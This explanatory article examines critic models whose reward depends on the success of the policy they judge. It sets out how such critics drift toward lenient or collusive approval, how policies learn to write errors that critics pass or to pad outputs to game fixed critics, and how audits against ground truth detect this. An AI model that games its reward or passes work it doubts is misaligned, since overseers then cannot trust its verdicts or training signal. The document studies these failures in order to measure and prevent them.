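# Leniency and collusion in critics rewarded for the success of the policy they oversee

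## What a critic does and what it can be paid for

In machine learning, a critic is a model that judges or comments on the work of another model, the policy. Developers use critics where people cannot read everything a policy produces. A critic can pick the best of several answers, send an answer back for repair, or supply the score from which the policy learns. Many critics are language models that also learn from rewards, which often depend on how well the policy does. Such a critic can sometimes get more reward by approving work than by judging it accurately. It may become lenient, lowering its standard for passing work, or the policy and critic may settle into behaviour that gets reward while the critic's verdicts stop showing how good the work is.

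Suppose a language model has to write a function that takes a list of meeting times and returns the number of rooms an office needs. Its program wrongly treats a meeting that ends at ten as overlapping with one that starts at ten, so it sometimes returns one room too many. A second model reads the task and the program, writes a review, and decides whether the program passes or fails. The first model is the policy, the second is the critic, the review is the critique, and the pass-or-fail decision is the verdict. Running the program against a test suite that includes a case for back-to-back meetings settles whether the program is right. A check like this, which neither the policy nor the critic can influence, is called ground truth.

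Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) built this arrangement in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. Their critic returns an analysis of the program, suggestions for changes and a judgment of "correct" or "incorrect", and the policy then uses the critique to write a new version. A sandbox runs the code and returns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. After training, the critic works from the task and the program alone, without the sandbox's results, and the cycle of critique and revision stops when it judges the program correct. If the critic wrongly judged the meeting program correct, the cycle would stop with the fault still in the code.

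Researchers also call the policy a generator, actor or solver, and the critic a verifier or judge. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, sort verifiers by what they examine and what they return. An outcome verifier examines only the final answer, while a process verifier examines each step of the reasoning. A discriminative verifier returns a number, while a generative one writes out its judgment.

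### How reward changes a model

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of one) after another from a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. As Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe it, training samples several outputs from the model, scores them, and shifts probability towards the ones with higher scores. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the basic algorithm, REINFORCE. For a single output $y$ to a prompt $x$, with reward $R$, it comes down to

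$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $\eta$ is the step size, and the gradient points in the direction that makes $y$ more probable. A large reward moves the parameters far in that direction, and a negative reward moves them away from it.

In practice it helps to compare outputs with one another. Xie and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of critiques of the same program and gives critique $i$ the advantage $A_i = (R_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the meeting program, and the revised program passes the tests after two of them. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the update makes the two successful critiques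 more likely. If all four rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

Each critique receives a single reward, which raises or lowers the probability of the analysis, the suggestions and the verdict together, regardless of which part helped. If critiques that end in "correct" receive higher rewards than critiques that end in "incorrect", approval becomes more common. This correlation is enough to make the critic more lenient, even without any intention on its part.

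The word "critic" also has an older, textbook meaning. In a classical actor-critic method, the critic is a value function, a network that forecasts how much reward the policy will get from a given situation. Training fits the forecast to the rewards received by minimising squared error, because, as the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the forecast that minimises mean squared error is the average. If a policy solves a task 30 per cent of the time, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.9 has one of 0.57, so the value function does worse by inflating its forecast. An inflated forecast doesn't help the policy either, because the algorithm subtracts the forecast from the reward, and a program that passes counts for only 0.1 instead of 0.7. GRPO replaces the value function with the group mean, so Xie and colleagues can train a critic that writes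 reviews without using a critic in the textbook sense.

### Four ways to pay a critic

How much a critic gains by approving a program depends on what its reward measures. Here, $y$ is the first program, $y'$ is the revised one, $T$ is the result of the hidden tests (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and $v$ is the critic's verdict (1 for pass, 0 for fail).

| Reward | What the critic earns | What a pass earns on a faulty program |
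|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward | 1 if $v = T(y)$, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Outcome reward | $T(y')$ | 1 if the revision comes out right anyway, otherwise 0 |
| Self-score reward | $v$, the critic's own score | 1 |
| Adversarial reward | +1 for catching the policy's fault, −1 for missing it | −1 |

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the accuracy reward in its first stage of training, with a reference check in place of the tests. Under this reward, the critic gets nothing for passing the faulty meeting program. But if a program has a 70 per cent chance of being right, given the evidence the critic can pick up, the critic gets an average reward of 0.7 for a pass and 0.3 for a fail, so it does best to pass all such programs, including the three in ten that are faulty. These false passes are errors under uncertainty, and distinguishing them from leniency requires separate measures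 of the critic's discrimination (how well it tells right work from wrong) and its false-pass rate (how much faulty work it lets through). Gaps in the ground truth are a separate problem, because the critic gets the full reward for passing the faulty program if nobody wrote a test for back-to-back meetings.

Under an outcome reward, the critic is rewarded when the policy succeeds after the critique. Xie and colleagues train their critic this way, and Xi and colleagues write the same reward as $r_{\text{refine}} = r_{\text{oracle}}(x, y')$. The critic's verdict is not in the formula and affects the reward only by changing what the policy writes next. During training, the policy writes a second version whatever the verdict. So if the critic wrongly calls the meeting program correct and the policy happens to compare the times properly on its second attempt, the critic still receives the full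 reward. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) makes the general point that a good final answer does not establish that the critique caused the improvement.

Luck of that kind probably matters less than the risk of spoiling good work. Xie and colleagues describe the effect of critiquing with two probabilities: $p_{cc}$, the chance that a correct program stays correct through a revision, and $p_{cw}$, the chance that a wrong program becomes correct. Suppose, as a simplification, that the policy leaves a program alone after a pass and revises it after a fail, and let $q$ be the chance that the program is right, on the evidence the critic has. A pass then earns $q$ on average, and a fail earns $q\,p_{cc} + (1-q)\,p_{cw}$. The pass earns more whenever

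$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{p_{cw}}{1-p_{cc}}.$$

Xie and colleagues illustrate weak critiquing with $p_{cc} = 0.7$ and $p_{cw} = 0.15$, which put the threshold at $q = 1/3$, so a critic can get more reward by passing a program that is probably faulty. Their values for strong critiquing, 0.9 and 0.3, move the threshold to $q = 3/4$, and the same reward then favours sending back programs that are probably right. Passing a faulty program gains the critic no reward on that program, barring luck, but a habit of leniency can still increase its total reward when repairs seldom succeed and revisions often break working code.

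All this assumes that someone outside measures the success. If "success" means the critic's own approval, the outcome reward has turned into a self-score reward. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, study a single model that writes an answer and then scores it against a checklist of $K$ requirements, with the share of requirements that it marks as met for its reward:

$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho(x, y, c_k),$$

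where $\rho$ is 1 if the model answers "yes" to requirement $c_k$ and 0 if it answers "no". In one of their examples the user wants three bullet points, some mention of Paris, and the word "travel" nowhere. An answer with four bullet points that gets the rest right deserves 2/3. A "yes" on the bullet points lifts the reward to 1 without any change to the answer. Undeserved approval pays directly here, every time. As Dash and colleagues point out, the measured reward can go up because the answers improve or because the verifier grows more permissive, and the number alone does not distinguish the two.

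A frozen critic's score still serves as the policy's reward, but the critic's parameters stay fixed while the policy trains, so its standard cannot change. Even so, the policy may well find answers that the critic overrates.

The adversarial reward sets the two models against each other. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a "sneaky generator" turns a correct step of a mathematical solution into a wrong one and a critic tries to detect the error. If the critic catches it, the critic gets +1 and the generator −1, and a miss reverses the signs. The critic always loses by approving a corrupted step, but if it saw only corrupted steps, it could win every round by objecting to everything. *SPC* therefore adds correct steps to the critic's training data and rewards accurate judgments of both kinds. The scheme must also reward the critic for detecting faults rather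 than causing them, since a critic rewarded whenever a program revised on its advice failed would have an incentive to give bad advice. Debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge, is another adversarial scheme.

Designers can add these rewards together. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards both accurate judgments and successful revisions. The second stage of Xi and colleagues' training uses the reward $r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1 r_{\text{dis}}$, where $r_{\text{dis}}$ is their accuracy reward and $\beta_1$ its weight, minus a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage critic. Without that penalty, adding an accuracy term with weight 1 to the simplified calculation above would move the threshold for weak critiquing from 0.33 to about 0.47, close to the 0.5 that a pure accuracy reward gives. The critic would still sometimes earn more by approving work that is probably faulty, but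 in a much narrower range of cases.

### Shared reward, shared weights, shared history

A critic can depend on the policy in three ways, which people often fail to distinguish when they say a critic is or is not "independent". The two can share a reward, meaning that the critic is rewarded when the policy succeeds. They can share weights, so that one set of parameters serves as both. They can also share a training history, if they began as copies of one model or learned from the same data.

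A critic and a policy can share a reward without sharing weights or much training history. Xie and colleagues start both from the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder, but their method treats the policy as a black box and needs no access to its parameters. A developer could train a critic in the same way for another company's policy, built on other data, and the critic would still be rewarded only when that policy got the program right.

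Classical actor-critic methods have long shared weights between the actor and the critic without giving them the same reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the policy and the value function are commonly two output heads of a single network. The algorithm adds their losses into one objective, but it still trains the value head on squared error and prevents the policy's term from adjusting the value forecast directly. Similarly, a language model that acts as author and reviewer under different prompts could be rewarded for the accuracy of its reviews. Because the two roles share weights, they also share a training history, so the reviewer can be separated from the author's reward but not from its history.

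In the game of Chen and colleagues, the generator and critic both begin as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then learn from different examples, hold separate parameters and earn opposite rewards. They may still share blind spots. Dash and colleagues use the term "correlated priors" for this problem when one model does both jobs, since the answers the generator produces most easily may be the ones on which the verifier is most overconfident. The same could hold for two recent copies of one model. If neither copy represents the difference between a meeting that ends at ten and one that runs past ten, opposed rewards will not expose the error, because the generator will not plant it deliberately and the critic will not detect it. A critic from another developer might detect it, but replacing the critic does not fix a reward that favors approval.

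In all three cases, the critic can learn while the policy stays fixed or while the policy is also learning. Xie and colleagues and Xi and colleagues keep the policy fixed. Co-training updates both models in the same run. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* alternates the two updates so that the critic's advice stays within what the policy can currently carry out, and V and colleagues list a system named RL-Tango that trains generator and verifier in tandem. Each model's updates then change the conditions under which the other learns, so a critic's habit of approval can shape what the policy learns to write.

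## How leniency differs from honest error

A critic that passes a faulty program has made an honest error if it missed the fault, and has been lenient if it picked up signs of the fault and passed the program anyway. A single verdict doesn't show which happened. With many verdicts and the ground truth for each, researchers can tell the two apart using signal detection theory, which has long been applied to human observers.

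### Discrimination and the bar

The theory supposes that the critic's evidence about an answer comes down to one number, which is higher when the answer looks more likely to be right. Right answers score higher on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The critic passes every answer that scores above some bar. Its discrimination, written $d'$ and read "d prime", is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. If $H$ is the share of right answers that the critic passes and $F$ is its false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that it passes, then

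$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.9) \approx 1.28$. The quantity $c$ is the height of the bar, measured from the midpoint between the two groups. A critic that approves more readily has a lower $c$. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to models that refuse unsafe requests.

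Suppose a critic reads 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right, and passes 540 of the right ones and 80 of the wrong ones. Then $H$ is 0.90, $F$ is 0.20, $d'$ is 2.12 and $c$ is −0.22. After more training, the critic reads the same answers and passes 595 of the right ones and 240 of the wrong ones, which raises its approval rate from 62 to 83.5 per cent. $H$ is now 0.992 and $F$ is 0.60, so $d'$ is 2.14 and $c$ is −1.32. The critic separates right from wrong as well as before, but its threshold for approval has dropped by 1.1 standard deviations.

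The 80 wrong answers that the critic passed at first were honest errors of the kind that an accuracy reward allows. With 600 right answers in 1,000 and a $d'$ of 2.12, passing every answer that is more likely right than wrong puts the bar at −0.19, almost exactly where the critic had it. At the later bar, the critic passes any answer with more than about an 8 per cent chance of being right. Under the outcome reward, the one-in-three threshold for weak critiquing would put the bar at −0.52 and the false-pass rate at 29 per cent. A developer who loses more by rejecting good work than by passing bad work might choose such a bar on purpose, so leniency has to be judged against a standard, which here is accuracy.

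A critic's leniency can change without any training. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 designs for critics built on language models. Their accuracy stayed between 92.7 and 98.3 per cent, but replacing a basic prompt with a long, detailed one cut the rate of lenient verdicts from 81.3 to 52.4 per cent. In *Context Over Content* (2026), critics tended to grow more lenient when the prompt mentioned consequences such as retraining or decommissioning. Critics can also rate work more leniently when it is presented as their own.

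Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that a critic can also become stricter, rather than more lenient, without getting better at detecting errors. Their critics checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, which always included the evidence of any error. The experimenters attached longer and longer accounts of how an assistant had supposedly verified each recommendation. On average, the critics still caught more than 99 per cent of the errors, but the most susceptible critic went from rejecting 58 per cent of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96 per cent.

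### What each measure detects

In the example with 1,000 answers, accuracy falls from 86 to 75.5 per cent. That drop is a warning, but a critic that had lost some of its discrimination could produce it too. The Matthews correlation measures how closely verdicts track ground truth. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they are unrelated:

$$\text{MCC} = (H - F)\,\sqrt{\frac{a\,(1-a)}{p\,(1-p)}}.$$

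Here $a$ is the share of all answers that are right, $p$ is the share that the critic passes, and $H$ and $F$ are its pass rates on right and wrong answers, as before. The Matthews correlation drops from 0.71 to 0.52 because a pass is now weaker evidence that an answer is right. Of the answers that the critic passed, 87 per cent were right at first and 71 per cent later. The correlation therefore shows when the critic's verdicts become less useful, and the false-pass rate shows when faulty work gets through. If $d'$ stays steady while these two change, that indicates that a higher bar would catch the faulty work again.

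That last inference assumes that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, which a single pair of rates can't confirm. *Judging the Judges* (2024) models leniency differently, with a critic that properly evaluates a share $P_c$ of the answers and calls each of the others correct with a fixed probability. In that model $H - F$ equals $P_c$, so the same counts would mean that the critic properly evaluated 70 per cent of the answers at first and only 39 per cent later, while approving nearly all the rest. Raising the critic's threshold for approval would then do little good.

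A developer can find out which account fits by asking the critic for scores instead of verdicts and then raising the threshold for a pass. If the false-pass rate returns to its old level without extra rejections of good work, the critic's discrimination was intact. Scores also let the developer measure discrimination without choosing a threshold, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) used AUC to test whether sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, only shifts the threshold. Across 168,000 trials, raising the temperature shifted the threshold and also increased discrimination. Developers therefore can't safely assume that a given change to a critic affects only its threshold or only its discrimination.

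$d'$ also can't be computed from verdicts alone when a critic passes everything, because both rates are then 1 and $z$ is infinite. A common correction adds half a case to each count of passes and one case to each total. In the example, this would give a $d'$ of about 0.1, regardless of what the critic could still distinguish.

### Three causes of a rising pass rate

If $a$ is the share of answers that are right, the pass rate is $aH + (1-a)F$. It can rise because the policy does better work, because the critic has softened, or because the policy has learned to make errors that look right. Each of these could take the critic in the example from 62 to 83.5 per cent approval:

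| | Right answers | Right ones passed | Wrong ones passed | False-pass rate | $d'$ | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 600 | 540 | 80 | 20% | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| Better work | 907 | 816 | 19 | 20% | 2.12 | 0.55 |
| Softer critic | 600 | 595 | 240 | 60% | 2.14 | 0.52 |
| Convincing errors | 600 | 540 | 295 | 74% | 0.65 | 0.21 |

The Matthews correlation depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so it falls almost as far when the policy improves as when the critic becomes more lenient. A developer who watched only that number might mistake the policy's improvement for a fault in the critic. Similarly, $d'$ depends on both the critic and the answers it evaluates, so it falls when errors become more convincing, even if the critic's parameters haven't changed.

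Two reruns separate the causes, provided the developer has kept an old copy of the critic and some old answers. First, the current critic rejudges the old answers. If it passes more of the wrong ones than the old critic did, it has become either more lenient or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and $d'$ shows which. Then the old critic judges the current answers. If it passes a larger share of the current wrong answers than of the old ones, the errors have become more convincing. If the work itself has improved, checking against ground truth will find more right answers.

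The causes can occur together, so a full comparison runs both critics on both sets of answers. An improving policy may also solve the easy problems first and leave errors that were always hard to spot, which would raise the false-pass rate without any learned deception. A critic that has become lenient only towards a new style of answer may judge the old answers exactly as before. Running both critics on the current answers reveals this leniency.

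Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turned the first rerun into a continuous monitor. The current critic regularly rescores a fixed set of items with human ratings, called anchors. The policy cannot affect these items, so only a change in the critic can change the gap between its scores and the human ones. Li tested the monitor on an actual version change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new items, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every twenty items, it detected the change in only 7 per cent of runs. A small shift towards leniency is therefore easy to miss when anchors are few and rescoring is infrequent. The method also assumes that the human ratings remain a valid standard.

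The training record cannot replace outside labels. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a fixed critic that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. They compare two cases, one in which every answer the critic accepts is right and one in which some are wrong. The critic returns the same rewards in both, so the policy receives the same updates and the logs have the same distribution. A monitor that reads only the logs therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

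Moya and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small language model trained to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The critic checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After training, the critic accepted 99.4 per cent of the answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. When the researchers also audited a quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to correct the training updates, 95.2 per cent of the answers were correct.

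### The hidden-anchor audit

The cause is harder to identify when one model is both policy and critic, because training changes the two together. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing a reference. Training made answers it had accepted more likely and answers it had rejected less likely. Zhou also compared every final answer with the reference solution, a check called the "hidden anchor" that played no part in the judging or the training. After two rounds of training, the self-judged pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy had gone from 0.209 to 0.202.

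Better work therefore does not explain this. To test whether the answers had changed, Zhou froze the original critic and had it judge the policy's wrong answers to a subset of 128 problems, from before and after training. The critic passed 65 per cent of the earlier answers and 89 per cent of the later ones. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the increase did not come from easy errors disappearing and hard ones remaining. The policy had learned to write errors that the same critic was more likely to pass.

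The new answers are enough to account for the rise, though the critic may also have become more lenient. Zhou doesn't report the updated critic's verdicts on the old answers, which would settle the question. True accuracy on the subset was about 0.30 after training. A critic that passes 89 per cent of the wrong answers and, as on the full test set, 96 per cent of the right ones would approve about 91 per cent overall. Zhou reports a pass rate of 0.909 for the subset.

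Results on the full test set support the same conclusion. In the run that Zhou reports in detail, the critic passed about 96 per cent of right answers both before and after training, but its false-pass rate rose from 65 to 91 per cent. Its discrimination ($d'$) therefore fell from about 1.4 to 0.5. If the critic had only lowered its bar and kept the same discrimination, it would have passed more than 99 per cent of right answers.

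Zhou then gave the same answers to models that had played no part in the training, so their standards could not have shifted. The false-pass rate rose from 0.48 to 0.57 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.76 to 0.92 for Gemma-3-12B, and from 0.57 to 0.77 for a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A panel of three model families that had to agree unanimously passed 55 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 44. Although the policy had trained only against its own judgments, its answers exploited weaknesses that other models share.

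The size of the effect depends a good deal on the set-up. Zhou had the policy answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the critic to approve. The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the policy could reason at length, its accuracy before training was 0.84 and the gap after training was only 0.086. With a Gemma model as both policy and critic, the inflation appeared in three of five runs.

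A critic told to work out the answer itself and to reject when uncertain still passed 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched, the false-pass rate fell to 1.2 per cent. The policy's answer was in the prompt both times. Such a critic passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so if it solves the problem independently, its false-pass rate can't exceed its own error rate, about 7 per cent here. In a stricter version, where the critic solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, it passed 97 per cent of the right answers and about 1 per cent of the wrong ones, a $d'$ above 4.

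So the critic could solve these problems, but it made little use of that ability when it judged in the ordinary way. This differs from leniency in the strict sense, because a higher bar for acceptance would not have helped it tell correct answers from incorrect ones again. The remedy works only if there is a final answer to compare and the critic is good enough to find it. On programming problems, a critic with 1.7 billion parameters did slightly worse when it had to commit to its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong.

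### Fixed critics that policies learned to exploit

A critic that never changes cannot become more lenient. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which they could compute the true reward exactly. Access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to find every smallest set of features that determines a given decision. The policy has to explain decisions by naming the features responsible. The true reward rises when the policy names features that matter and falls when it adds ones that don't.

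One flawed critic checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that named all ten features always passed. In one run, this critic's score for the policy reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had begun to pad its explanations, and late in training it might cite eight features when three determined the decision. Policies trained on the exact reward from the same starting point reached 0.838 and 0.905.

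Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each critic's selection error, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher. The critic that rewarded padding had a selection error of 0.208. Selection error matters more than generous scoring alone, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the advantages unchanged in group relative policy optimisation, so a critic that overrates all answers equally does no harm. One language-model critic scored explanations at 0.884 early in training, when their true score was 0.731, but its selection error was only 0.090. The policy trained on it ended at 0.865, level with the policies trained on the exact reward, though this was a single run.

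Pass-or-fail verdicts lack this protection, because a lower standard produces more ties. If the verdicts in the earlier example were independent, all four answers in a group would pass 15 per cent of the time at first and 49 per cent later, and the policy learns nothing from such a group. Arunkumar and colleagues found an extreme case with a critic that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. Nearly every explanation did, so 137 of 150 training steps provided no training signal.

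Critics that overrated the work did 2.3 times as much damage as critics that underrated it, for the same amount of selection error reaching the policy's updates. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The padding critic did harm in all ten replication runs, and clear harm in seven. The harm was much smaller than in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain why. All the policies were small, at about 4 billion parameters, so the direction of the result is better supported than its size.

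Open-ended work has no exact oracle, so Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three stronger models in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions, with a reward based on how many rubric items a fixed critic marked as met. Every 25 training steps, they took the items the critic had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the critic, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on the medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on the scientific ones. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend.

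Before the training runs, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10 per cent of the medical items in answers from the untrained policy. An error rate measured on ordinary answers is a poor guide to the errors a policy will find once it trains against the critic. The types of mistake hardly changed during training. A common one was to credit an item that required two things when the answer supplied only one. The panel is also made of models, so it may make some of the same mistakes, and each configuration had only one training run.

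Problems remained on the medical questions even with the stronger critic in training. When the panel of three models used the rubric to compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's, it preferred the trained policy's on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9 per cent to checking for errors or unwanted content. Even a critic that applied such a rubric perfectly would have rewarded some of these changes, so checking its verdicts against the rubric would reveal neither leniency nor error.

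## Critics rewarded for the policy's revised answer

A critic can learn to be lenient even when the policy it judges never changes. Under an outcome reward, a critic that flags an answer (fails it and advises a change) gains extra reward only if the policy then corrects a wrong answer, and loses reward if the policy makes a correct answer wrong.

### When silence pays

The earlier threshold for weak and strong critiquing takes a simpler form if $a$ is the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer ($p_{cw}$) and $b$ the chance that it spoils a right one ($1-p_{cc}$). With $q$ again the chance that the answer is right, on the critic's evidence, flagging earns more than passing only if

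$$q < \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.20$, which puts the bar at 0.2. If the critic thinks an answer is 70 per cent likely to be wrong, it can expect a reward of 0.30 for passing the answer and 0.275 for flagging it, so it does better to pass. Flagging is the better choice only when the critic is more than 80 per cent sure the answer is wrong.

Only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ matters. If revisions never spoiled right answers, the critic could flag everything without losing reward, and if they never fixed wrong ones, flagging would never increase its reward. A policy that is quick to change its answers can easily have a high $b$. *ReCrit* (2026), which studies critique of scientific answers, found that ordinary supervised training could teach a model to change answers more often without teaching it when a change was justified. In the strongest of these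 runs, the paper's measure of sycophancy was higher than its measure of correction.

The chance of a repair depends on the policy as well as the critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* tested this on writing tasks, with a language model giving all scores on a ten-point scale. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the judged quality of the critiques by 0.13, but the same 8-billion-parameter policy followed the critiques less closely, and the gain from revision grew by only 0.09. Keeping the critiques fixed and using the larger model to revise increased the gain by 0.31.

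One of their examples is a martial-arts story in which calligraphy was supposed to shape the plot. The smaller critic asked for local changes, such as adding a rival, and the policy made most of them. The larger critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending, and the policy adopted only fragments. The judge rated the larger critic's advice higher (9.00 against 8.33) but the policy's compliance with it lower (3.50 against 8.75). A critic rewarded for the outcome may receive no more reward for sound advice that the policy mostly fails to follow than for giving no advice.

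The same invented figures show why the critic may learn to pass answers faster than it learns to help repair them. Suppose it writes four critiques of one answer, two that pass it and two that flag it. If the answer is wrong, the passes get no reward, and there is only about a 10 per cent chance that at least one flag leads to a repair. Without a repair, all four rewards are zero and the critic learns nothing. If the answer is right, there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one flag leads the policy to spoil it, and the update then favours the passes. As flags become rarer, the critic also has fewer chances to discover advice that works.

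### Conservative and aggressive critics

Xi and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour in an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They built both models from Qwen2.5-3B. They trained the policy to solve problems and to revise its answers as critiques directed, and then froze it. The critic first learned to imitate critiques by an instruction-tuned version of the same model, which the researchers had filtered by whether the revision came out right. It then trained by reinforcement learning under one of three rewards. With $T$ for the ground-truth result, $y$ for the first answer and $y'$ for the revision, these were

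$$r_{\text{refine}} = T(y'), \qquad r_{\Delta} = T(y') - T(y),$$

$$r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong and } y' \text{ is right,} \\ 0.2 & \text{if both are right,} \\ 0 & \text{if } y' \text{ is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

With $r_{\text{refine}}$ and $r_{\Delta}$, the critic became conservative. The policy changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but hardly got better at fixing wrong answers, because the critic encouraged it to keep its first answer. With $r_{\text{correction}}$, the critic became aggressive, and the policy fixed more wrong answers but still changed right answers to wrong ones. Under each reward, the critic's verdicts improved on either the right answers or the wrong ones and got worse on the other group. A change in how readily the critic accepts answers as right would produce this pattern.

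The reward $r_{\Delta}$ gives no credit for answers that were right all along, but it did no better than $r_{\text{refine}}$. The term it subtracts, $T(y)$, depends only on the first answer, which the critic cannot change, so the rewards for all critiques of the same answer shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. For example, if the first answer was right, a critique that preserves it earns 0 instead of 1, and one that spoils it earns −1 instead of 0.

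The third reward does change the ranking, because preserving a right answer is worth only a fifth as much as fixing a wrong one. Flagging then earns more whenever

$$q < \frac{a}{a + 0.2\,b}.$$

With the same $a$ and $b$ as before, the bar moves from 0.2 to 0.56, so the critic does best by flagging even some answers that are more likely right than wrong. The problem grows as the policy gets better at revising. With the values for strong critiquing, $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the bar is 0.94.

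The policy's parameters stayed fixed in these runs, so it could not learn to write more convincing errors or to coordinate with the critic. The leniency therefore arose without collusion. The reward and the policy's limited skill at revising are enough to explain it.

### Two-stage training

Xi and colleagues responded with their two-stage method, which trains the critic's verdicts before it adds $r_{\text{refine}}$. Leaving out the drift penalty, the second-stage reward, with weight $\beta_1$ on accuracy, puts the bar at

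$$\frac{a + \beta_1}{a + b + 2\beta_1}.$$

$\beta_1$ is 0.2 in the paper's main set-up and 0.9 in its sensitivity tests. For each reward, the table shows the value of $q$ below which flagging earns more. Its first row uses the invented figures, and the other two use the earlier values for weak and strong critiquing.

| $a$ | $b$ | $r_{\text{refine}}$ or $r_{\Delta}$ | $r_{\text{correction}}$ | $r_{\text{refine}}$, $\beta_1 = 0.2$ | $r_{\text{refine}}$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ |
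|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

A larger accuracy term brings the bar closer to 0.5, whether the outcome reward alone would make the critic too lenient or too strict.

The main experiments covered three sets of mathematics problems, including the multiple-choice set AQuA. The next table gives the results, in per cent, for the 7-billion-parameter models. Xi and colleagues ran CTRL, the outcome-reward method of Xie and colleagues, as a comparison.

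| Critic's training | MATH, final answers | MATH, verdicts | GSM8K, final answers | GSM8K, verdicts | AQuA, final answers | AQuA, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.7 | – | 75.7 | – | 63.4 | – |
| Imitation only | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 71.7 |
| Two-stage training | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 65.8 | 78.1 |

The paper's headline gain of 9.02 percentage points is the average improvement over having no critic. The average improvement over CTRL is 3.9 points, and only 0.8 on AQuA. CTRL made verdicts slightly more accurate than imitation alone did, so an outcome reward does not always make them less accurate. Retroformer, an older outcome-reward method, raised verdict accuracy in three of six comparisons and lowered it in the other three.

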